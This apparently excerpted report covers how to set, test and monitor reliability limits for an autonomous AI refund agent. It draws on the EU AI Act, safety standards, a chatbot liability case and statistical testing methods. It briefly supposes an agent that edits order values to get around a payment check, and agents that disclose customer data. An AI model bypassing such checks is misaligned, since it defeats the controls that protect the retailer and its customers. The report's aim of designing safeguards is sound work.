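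One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that spell out how to meet a law. A company doesn't have to follow them, but if it does, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

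The European standards bodies published the first standard in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and the others are still in development. The most relevant here is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness that the Spanish AI agency AESIA singles out in a guide to the subject. Until it is ready, providers have no official method for deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate. Even the finished standard may mainly explain how to measure accuracy rather than set a required level, because a single figure is unlikely to suit both exam marking and border control.

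The 2026 amendments also make reproducibility part of a legal test. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards against it are inadequate. Reproducibility alone is not enough for a ban, so a provider can sell an image generator whose underlying model could produce this material if its safeguards reliably prevent it.

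### Would the refund agent be high-risk?

The refund agent is almost certainly outside the high-risk category. The closest entries in Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, are those on essential services, which cover decisions about public benefits, people's creditworthiness and some kinds of insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes the public benefits decisions as ones made by authorities, so that entry doesn't cover a shop's decision about a £40 refund.

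The agent isn't a safety component either. The amended Act excludes systems used only for efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The answer could change if the retailer also had the agent assess whether customers were likely to repay before offering them payment by instalments. Judging creditworthiness is a high-risk use. The law firm William Fry explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with one high-risk function among several is high-risk as a whole, so the rules would cover the refund work too. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. Checking refund claims for fraud wouldn't have the same effect, because the entry on creditworthiness exempts the detection of financial fraud.

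If the retailer uses the agent for customers in the EU, a few duties apply anyway, even if it is based in Britain. The duty to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). The retailer must also help its staff understand the AI they work with, though it needn't guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Data-protection law also applies, so disclosing a customer's address can be illegal whether a person or an agent does it.

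The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and much less by whether a person approves each action. An unsupervised agent that sends hundreds of wrong payments a year faces fewer rules than software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review. That is defensible, because missing out on a job usually matters more than losing £40. But it means the Act doesn't specify how reliable a system must be before it can work alone.

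### AI in safety functions

Safety engineers have rules for reliability, including the numerical safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, but few that fit AI. The 2010 edition of that standard lists AI only as a software technique for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" at the three strictest levels. Engineers, including Lundteigen, generally treat the standard as ruling out machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024) confirmed that the established safety standards didn't cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

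TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways, first by how well engineers can show that it is safe. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can use other methods to show that it has the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A large language model would probably be in Class III for most safety functions, since its developers can neither specify its behaviour in full nor explain it.

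The second classification is by how the AI is used:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but only for tasks such as diagnosis |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
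| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it |

The retailer could use the report's usage levels to design the agent, although the report isn't about refunds. Suppose ordinary software in the payment system rejects any refund larger than the original order. That check serves as the safety function. If the agent can't change or bypass the check, the arrangement resembles level D, and the retailer can rely on the check even while knowing little about the model. If the agent could edit order values, it could get around the check, and the retailer would need much stronger evidence about the agent itself.

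Where engineers can't show directly that AI complies with an existing standard, TR 5469 suggests dividing the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties that matter for the application and set criteria for accepting them. TR 5469 warns that test results become less reliable if a model keeps learning, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. It doesn't set a failure rate, and as a technical report it contains no requirements that a company could claim to meet.

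The TS 22440 series should go further. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part on 11 April 2026, when that part still had several stages to go. In September, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train maker Alstom still described TR 5469 as a stopgap. They added that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it.

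### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators limit how often aircraft functions may fail, but they approve ordinary software by examining how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic, compared with 26 if it could have only minor effects. At the strictest level, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also show that the tests exercised every condition in every decision in the code.

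This approach doesn't transfer well to a language model. Nobody can trace the rule "never refund more than the order value" to particular numbers among the model's billions of weights. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that measuring how much of the code the tests cover doesn't work for AI either. A model's code is a fairly short program that runs in much the same way for every input, so a few tests could cover all of it and reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

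The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative for machine learning. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The refund agent would probably count as one of the more autonomous systems. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, the high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

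The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that engineers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in use. The agency prefers to start with applications where a failure would do little harm. Regulators can assess a frozen model once and know that the assessment still applies the following month. A retailer that rents a model has no such assurance unless the provider lets it keep using the same version.

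### Early work on agents

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. The request covered attacks, hidden backdoors, and the risk that a model nobody has tampered with might still threaten "confidentiality, availability, or integrity". In February the center announced an initiative on standards for agents, whose subjects include security, identity and interoperability.

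Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues replied in March with Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They argued that unreliable behaviour is a security problem even without an attacker. In their example, an airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two, so the airline enforces its policy inconsistently. They also mention New York City's official chatbot, which gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question.

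The argument works better for some failures than for others. If the refund agent accidentally discloses a customer's address, the customer has lost confidentiality just as if someone had stolen it. Paying £44 instead of £40 is harder to describe as a security failure, and doing so would blur the distinction between reliability and security. The Princeton team is probably right, though, that existing American security guidance leaves a gap. They note that NIST's main frameworks deal with adversaries and don't fully cover failures of this kind.

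They recommend repeated tests under varied conditions, regular re-evaluation, and a shared system for reporting incidents like the one in aviation. They also want companies to set reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before deployment. They want these thresholds to be higher for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant, but don't propose a figure for either. Their range of 99.9% to 99.999% applies to autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure, and they say no current agent comes close to it.

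The response is less convincing about aviation because it oversimplifies DO-178C as requiring deterministic behaviour. Most of the standard's objectives concern plans, requirements, reviews and tests, so making a language model repeat its outputs exactly would leave nearly all of them unmet. The Princeton team doesn't treat determinism as enough either. They prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks to an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably, because operators can work around known failures. By that reasoning, Agent A is the better choice once the retailer knows which requests it gets wrong.

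Singapore has gone further than the United States in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, and its four parts advise companies to assess the risks beforehand and limit what the agent can do, make particular people accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly.

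The framework is more practical than the AI Act for a retailer because it deals with an agent's tools and permissions. It recommends deciding when a person must approve an action, especially if the consequences are serious or irreversible. A workable reading is that a person approves refunds above, say, £200 and the agent pays the rest. A stricter reading could require approval for every refund, and the agent would then no longer work autonomously. The framework lets the company choose the threshold and does not set a permitted failure rate.

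### Liability without a reliability standard

A company can be liable for an agent's mistake even when no standard states how reliable the agent should have been. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Moffatt had bought tickets after his grandmother's death and applied for the discount within the 90 days the chatbot had mentioned. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

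The airline argued that the chatbot had linked to another page of its website, which gave the correct policy. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

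The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the chatbot gave one wrong answer, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the airline had not taken reasonable care. The tribunal did not ask how often the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt would have lost the same money even if the chatbot had answered 99.9% of questions correctly. Evidence of thorough testing might have helped Air Canada show that it had taken reasonable care, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

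The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the Princeton team goes too far in saying that the case established companies' legal responsibility for what their agents produce. Nobody showed that the chatbot used a language model, and it only gave information, whereas the refund agent also pays money. Still, the tribunal's reasoning applies easily to a retailer whose agent promises a customer £400 in writing. The customer would probably have to show that relying on the promise caused a loss, for example because they bought a replacement that the refund was supposed to cover.

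### Decisions left to the retailer

If the retailer voluntarily followed the AI Act's high-risk rules and Singapore's framework, it would have a list of risks, a log, a way to stop the agent, a named manager and a declared level of accuracy. It could do all this whether its agent failed on 0.1% of cases or 5%.

A retailer would also have to decide whether skipped checks and handovers to employees count as failures, because this changes the accuracy figure it declares. If it publishes the figure without explaining these choices, it may comply with the wording of the rules and still mislead readers.

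Article 9 requires regular review, and the Princeton team recommends fresh tests at intervals, but neither gives a schedule. If the provider updates the model every two months and the retailer retests once a year, most versions will handle real refunds before the retailer has tested them. It would be sensible to retest before every known model change and to keep rerunning the tests periodically to detect unannounced changes.

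The retailer also has to choose how much testing is enough. The Princeton team's five runs per task can reveal an agent that often contradicts itself, but would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The AI Act requires a threshold but doesn't state how many cases a provider must test or how confident the provider must be in the result. An agent that passes 100 test cases and one that passes 100,000 could both be declared 100% accurate, although the evidence for the second is far stronger.

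## How much testing shows that an error rate is low enough?

An agent that passes every test may still fail in use, because the tests may not have included the requests it gets wrong. If a tester draws n requests independently from real use, and the agent fails each with probability p, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails on 1% of requests would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, but 300 in a row only 5% of the time.

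After 300 tests without a failure, the retailer can therefore rule out failure probabilities above about 1% with 95% confidence. An agent worse than that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

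| Tests without a failure | Highest failure probability, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one per million |

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. With smaller numbers it exaggerates the risk, giving 75% instead of 53% for four tests.

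The upper bound on an agent's error rate depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the agent. If one agent has passed 300 tests and another 3,000, their bounds are 1% and 0.1%, but the first could easily be the better agent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using such bounds as if they were cautious estimates can backfire in later decisions. A retailer that chose between these agents by comparing their bounds would favour the one with more tests.

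### Testing the refund agent

The retailer set its limits by severity, and the number of tests it needs varies just as widely:

| Kind of failure | Permitted rate | Tests needed, if none fails | Computing cost at 10p a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | £300,000 |
| Refund paid to a stranger's account | 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 | £6,000 |
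| Wrong refund amount | 1 in 200 | 598 | £60 |
| Clumsy or misspelt note | 1 in 20 | 59 | £6 |

Three million tests is 30 years' worth of requests. Running them would take about two days with 1,000 copies of the agent, each taking a minute per case, but finding enough realistic cases would be harder. The retailer may have records of a few hundred thousand past requests, and it would have to invent the rest.

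Even the easier tests can fail an agent that is well within the limit. An agent that pays the wrong amount in 1 case in 1,000 has one-fifth of the allowed error rate, but only a 55% chance of getting through 598 cases without a mistake. A sensible test therefore allows a few failures and uses more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify control systems that learn by trial and error, calculates how many cases are needed for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. The tester needs 45 cases if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do.

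To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets the retailer's limit of 1 error in 200 cases, a test needs about 600 cases if no failures are permitted, 950 if one is, 1,260 if two are and 1,550 if three are. If the retailer runs 1,550 cases and permits up to three failures, an agent that errs once in 1,000 cases will pass 93% of the time.

The decision should rest on the upper bound on the error rate rather than the observed rate. In an example from Zhao, a support service has an estimated serious failure rate of 1.8%, and the limit is 2.5%. The upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the service, but it doesn't prove that the service is over the limit either.

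The retailer also has to set the number of cases and permitted failures in advance. Suppose its engineers test 598 cases, find a failure, adjust the agent's instructions and try again. Each version whose error rate is just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after 20 such versions the chance that at least one has passed is 64%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often the tester looks at the running results, and they need only moderately more tests. These bounds let a tester stop early when testing one version, but they don't correct for trying many versions until one passes.

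### Very low failure rates

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing with ordinary software decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

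Testing takes less time for a system that seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be tested on enough inputs in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so testers can't speed them up in this way. The refund agent gets a request about every five minutes and is easy to copy, so it is closer to the system with monthly inputs. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test.

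Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs, but finding just the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

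*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair reduces the failure rate by less.

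They also calculated what a failure-free period implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a period t₀ without one, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the refund agent has handled 100,000 cases without a disclosure, it has a 50% chance of handling the next 100,000 without one. After three million cases without a disclosure, that chance rises to 97%.

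A stronger claim requires other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar products, good development methods and mathematical proofs, and concluded that even together these aren't enough. In their example, someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must already believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

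A proof that covers most inputs can considerably reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* explains that if a proof rules out failures in all but a share w of use, the overall failure probability is w times the failure probability within that share. Nobody can prove much about what a large language model will write, but the retailer can apply the idea to the software around the model.

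Suppose the database lets the agent open only the account of the customer who has logged in, so a disclosure is possible only in the 1% of cases that involve a shared account. To keep the overall rate below one per million, the agent's rate in those cases must be below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 disclosure-free tests on shared accounts, instead of three million on all kinds of request.

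### What can invalidate the bound

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task, but warns that these bounds hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. A bound on the refund agent's error rate also depends on untested assumptions, which are easy to break.

The most obvious mistake is to test on inputs unlike those in real use. In the earlier example, foreign-currency orders made up 1% of requests and failed 55% of the time. If all the failures are wrong amounts and the tester leaves those orders out because they are hard to simulate, the agent will fail on about 0.45% of test cases, just under the limit of 1 in 200, but on 1% of real requests. More tests of the same kind would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong figure.

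Zhao distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to decide whether to accept a system, and compares them to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor spends extra time on manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, whereas an examiner looks for something closer to ordinary driving. Benchmarks with deliberately hard questions resemble the lessons, so their failure rates may differ greatly from failure rates in actual use.

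The retailer's best source of acceptance tests is a random sample of recent requests, including routine ones. These conversations can't be replayed exactly, because a customer's next message depends on what the agent has just asked. The retailer therefore has to use a simulated customer, which may be clearer and more patient than a real one.

Another mistake is to count repeated runs as separate tasks. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks five times each and sees no failures. If the agent behaves like Agent A, which always gives the same result for the same input, the four extra runs of each task add nothing. If it behaves like Agent B, whose failures are random, all 5,000 runs count. Statisticians describe cases in between with a correlation ρ between two runs of the same task, which is 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B. For N tasks with m runs each, the effective sample size is

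N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the 5,000 runs provide about as much information as 1,190 independent tests (5,000 / 4.2). The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.25%, four times the 0.06% that the tester would get by treating every run as independent. Repeating the same 1,000 tasks more times would hardly help, because even unlimited runs would provide only as much information as 1,250 independent tests.

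The formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, so it is only a rule of thumb when there are no failures. In that case the correlation can't be estimated from the results either, because all the runs agree. GPT-5.5's three runs per task on Princeton's airline tasks imply a correlation of about 0.6, but another agent's could be quite different. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each task once. Repeats help show whether a failure is reproducible, but to bound the failure probability the retailer should run 5,000 different requests once each.

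Results on different requests can be correlated too. If 500 test cases depend on the same paragraph of the refund policy, the agent may get them all right or all wrong. Zhao warns that such links can make 2,000 responses much less informative than 2,000 independent trials.

A faulty oracle is harder to notice. If it catches only half of all disclosures, 3,000 apparently clean tests show only that the rate is below 0.2%, rather than below 0.1%. If it never detects a certain kind of disclosure, such as an address inside an attachment, the tests provide no evidence about that kind. The retailer can check the oracle by planting known disclosures among the transcripts. If the oracle catches all 200 planted examples, the 3/n rule shows that it misses less than 1.5% of disclosures like those.

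False alarms become a burden in large tests. An oracle that wrongly flags 1% of good outcomes would raise 30,000 false alarms in three million tests. Checking them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. A second language model could recheck them, but as Zhao notes, agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

The bound also applies only to the version tested. If the provider replaces the model halfway through 3,000 tests, the retailer has only 1,500 tests of the model it will use, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

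### Searching for the inputs that fail

In random testing, most runs fall on cases the agent handles well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a tester needs about ten million random runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. They propose finding where failures concentrate, testing those cases more often, and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

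They took nine school arithmetic problems and turned them into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template produced about 100,000 versions. They tested three small models from 2024 and 2025, and took each model's answer by majority vote over several runs. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of versions, at first with every value for each blank equally likely, and record which ones the model gets wrong.
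2. Raise the probability of the values that appear in the failures. If the fraction 2/7 appears in most of them, the next batch will contain it more often.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, changing the probabilities only a little each time.
4. Mix the result with 10% to 50% of the original distribution, so that every version still has some chance of appearing.
5. Estimate the failure rate from a sample of the new mix, giving each failure a weight that undoes the change.

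For a version z, the weight is its probability in the original distribution, P(z), divided by its probability in the tests, Q(z):

estimated failure rate = average of f(z) × P(z) / Q(z)

Here f(z) is 1 if the model fails on z and 0 if it succeeds. If one kind of problem makes up 1% of the original distribution but 50% of the tests, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of golf balls that are blue was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of a Qwen model came when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. The model had started converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.

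Because of this concentration, the method could need far fewer samples than random testing for an equally precise estimate. The largest reduction was by a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The next largest for any pair of model and template was by a factor of about 17, and many were between one and five.

Voting explains part of the difference. The 156-fold saving came with a vote over 16 runs, and the same model and template showed almost no saving with a vote over four. A vote removes most random errors and leaves the recurring ones, which are easier to locate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting, and the refund agent acts on a single run.

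The method also hasn't yet produced precise estimates at the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) of the paper's title. Its precise estimates were for failure rates of roughly 0.01% and above. When a model never failed in a million samples, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, which is the zero-failure bound at a higher confidence level.

The search can't improve until it finds a failure, because a batch without failures leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the failure rate is one per million, ten batches of 100,000 have a 37% chance of containing no failures. The method therefore seems better suited to finding wrong amounts than disclosures.

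To search for wrong amounts, the retailer could build templates from the currency, number of items, discounts and dates, using their real frequencies as the original distribution. The search would soon find the foreign-currency orders, and engineers would know what to repair. It wouldn't find a failure that depends on something the templates leave out, such as a customer's sarcasm.

### Making rare failures common

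Random failures on a single input need a different method. In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz estimated how often a model makes a given mistake when it runs repeatedly on the same prompt (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). This per-input failure probability, q(x), is different from the failure probability over all real use.

Their models had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to write more secure code. In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes one line of a program that compares two secret codes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information, instead of a secure one that prevents this leak. Two thousand runs typically contain no failures.

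To amplify the failure, ALE compares the probabilities that the model gave each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. It then reverses the change and exaggerates it:

log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] − a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Higher values produce an artificial model that fails more often.

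The next step is to find a value of α that makes failures common without making nearly every output fail. The software does this by measuring how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, so nobody has to judge them at this stage. In the example, it chose 4.5.

The last step is the estimate. At 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The token probabilities in those failures show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Assuming that it follows a straight line, the tester extends the line back to the fine-tuned model:

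log failure rate at −1 ≈ log failure rate at 4.5 − 5.5 × slope

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 judged runs, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. On longer pieces of code, one estimate was too high by a factor of five and another was too low by a factor of eight.

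They also tried reweighting the same failures, much as Kim and colleagues do. This worked well when the artificial model made the same mistakes as the real one. In one task the two models shared no mistakes, and reweighting gave a rate nearly 80 times too low, while the straight line came within about 30% of the actual rate.

An estimate that is off by a factor of three is accurate enough to show whether fine-tuning has made a failure much rarer, but not whether an agent close to a limit meets it. The evidence is also limited to one small model and short pieces of code. A model's provider could use ALE, but a retailer that rents the model normally can't, because the method requires the full token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning.

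Both methods save runs by assuming something about where the failures lie. The search for failure-prone inputs suits reproducible failures like Agent A's, while ALE suits random ones like Agent B's:

| Method | What the tester assumes about the failures | What the tester can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from real use | Nothing about where they lie | Failures rarer than about 3/n |
| Search and reweighting, Kim and colleagues | They concentrate on certain values of features that the templates vary | Failures that depend on other features, or that are too rare to start the search |
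| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | The tester can recognise them, and reversing the fine-tuning makes them more common | Failures of an unexpected kind, or that the fine-tuning didn't affect |

### Can software failures have a probability?

All these methods treat failures as random. Khlaaf objects to this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Hardware parts fail at random, for example from radiation damage, so engineers can measure the average time between failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause in the design and will recur until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and fails to uncover the design problems that make software fail. She considers such measures even less suitable for AI because machine-learning models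 are complex.

Butler and Finelli accept that in one sense software is simply correct or incorrect. But they add that inputs arrive from the environment in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random times even if the program is deterministic. Zhao attributes the randomness to the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs cause failures and which will arrive next.

Agent A shows why this reply works. All its failures are systematic, yet the retailer can predict that about 1% of next year's requests will fail if the mix of requests stays the same. The objection applies even less to Agent B, because a language model that samples its words adds a second source of chance.

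Khlaaf is right that a failure rate doesn't show what to repair. A retailer that knows only that 1% of refunds are wrong can't tell that the currency conversion is at fault. She is also right that a general-purpose model has no single failure rate, because nobody has specified the conditions of its use. Like Zhao, she wants those conditions defined first. She doesn't reject probabilities altogether, since her own example of a risk assessment puts the likelihood of biased output between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

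The disagreement matters most for very low rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but describes extremely high reliability as very difficult to show this way. A measured probability is a sound basis for the retailer's limit on wrong amounts, but for disclosures the retailer has to rely mainly on design, such as restricting which accounts the agent can open.

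### Monitoring after release

Once the agent is in use, every request is a draw from the operational profile. The retailer still needs an oracle, because nobody knows the correct outcome of a live case until someone checks it, and most overpayments don't lead to complaints.

Suppose an employee rechecks 100 random cases a week, and the retailer raises an alarm if four or more have the wrong amount. If the agent's error rate is exactly at its limit of 0.5%, a false alarm will occur about once in 11 years. If a change in the model raises the rate to 2%, the alarm will take seven weeks on average, and by then the agent will have paid about 270 wrong refunds. Rerunning a stored set of 1,550 test cases overnight would probably reveal the change by morning, but the retailer also needs the weekly checks because it would rerun the set only if it knew or suspected that something had changed.

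Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, recommends turning every failure that occurs in live use into a permanent test, and blocking any release that fails a critical test. This is a good way to stop old failures from returning, but the collection soon becomes a list of unusual cases, so the retailer shouldn't use it to estimate the failure rate. Engineers may also tune the agent to the stored tests, so Liang wants some test cases to be hidden from developers and changed regularly.

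Zhao proposes that each reliability claim should name the version and conditions it covers, with a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier reassessment. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions, tools or permissions | The measured failure rates | Repeat the acceptance tests before release |
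| Different mix of familiar requests | The overall rate | Recalculate it from the rates for each kind of request |
| New kind of request or new refund policy | The coverage of the tests | Write and run new cases |
| New judge or grading rules | Comparisons with earlier results | Grade a stored sample by both the old and new methods |
| More failures than expected in the weekly checks | The original conclusion | Restrict the agent and investigate |

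If the retailer recorded the failure rate for each kind of request, it can recalculate p with the new shares without running any new tests.

A repair should also count as a change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that only a long period without failures shows that it hasn't. A provider's good record isn't a substitute for testing either. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion. If n earlier products made by the same method all met their targets, the observer should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting its target. After four model updates that met their targets, the fifth would have an 83% chance of doing so.

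Disclosures need a stricter trigger. One disclosure wouldn't show that the agent is over its limit, but two in a year would be strong evidence that it is, because the chance of two at the permitted rate is only about 0.5%. The retailer should still investigate after the first, since waiting for strong evidence would mean waiting for a second customer to be harmed.

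## How far can repetition, automatic checks and limited permissions reduce the risk?

Testing measures how often the refund agent fails but doesn't prevent the failures. To reduce the risk, the retailer can run the agent several times on the same request and compare the results. It can also add barriers, which are safeguards outside the model that stop a wrong action or limit its effect.

### Taking a majority vote

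In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann considered circuits made of simple parts that each occasionally give a wrong output, and he proposed redundancy as the solution. According to Leverentz and Thomas's summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (2018), enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

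The simplest version runs three copies and follows the majority. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies fail:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, a majority vote of three fails 2.8% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It calculates that, if the outputs are independent, five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and up to 13 votes reduce it to 3.4 errors per million.

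Reproducible failures break this assumption. Suppose an agent always fails on 5% of inputs and fails at random on about 5.3% of runs on the rest, so that its overall rate is still 10%. Voting removes most of the random failures and none of the reproducible ones:

| Runs per request | All failures random | Half reproducible | All reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
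| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Very many | Near 0% | 5.0% | 10% |

The refund agent's failures cluster on a few kinds of request, so voting would help less than its average failure rate suggests. In the earlier example, it failed on 0.2% of simple refunds, 3% of partial refunds and 55% of foreign-currency orders. Suppose three copies each propose an amount, the payment system pays only after comparing them, and all wrong copies propose the same wrong amount. The retailer can follow the majority, or pay only when all three agree and send the other cases to an employee:

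| Kind of request | Failures a year, one run | Failures, majority of three | Failures, all three must agree | Cases sent to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, single item | 180 | 1 | Under 1 | 539 |
| Partial refund, several items | 270 | 24 | Under 1 | 786 |
| Order in a foreign currency | 550 | 575 | 166 | 742 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 600 | 167 | 2,067 |

The majority vote slightly increases errors on foreign-currency orders, because most runs usually agree on the wrong amount. Overall, it prevents 400 errors a year, and the two extra runs per order cost £20,000 a year at 10p a run. That is more than the £10,000 the retailer saves at £25 an error, but less than the £30,000 the retailer and its customers save together if each error also costs the customer £50.

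Paying only when the copies agree works much better in this example, where employees would see just 2% of cases, but only because the foreign-currency failures vary from run to run. If the agent instead failed every time on the same 55% of foreign-currency orders, all three copies would agree on the wrong amount and nobody would see a warning.

### Different models, similar mistakes

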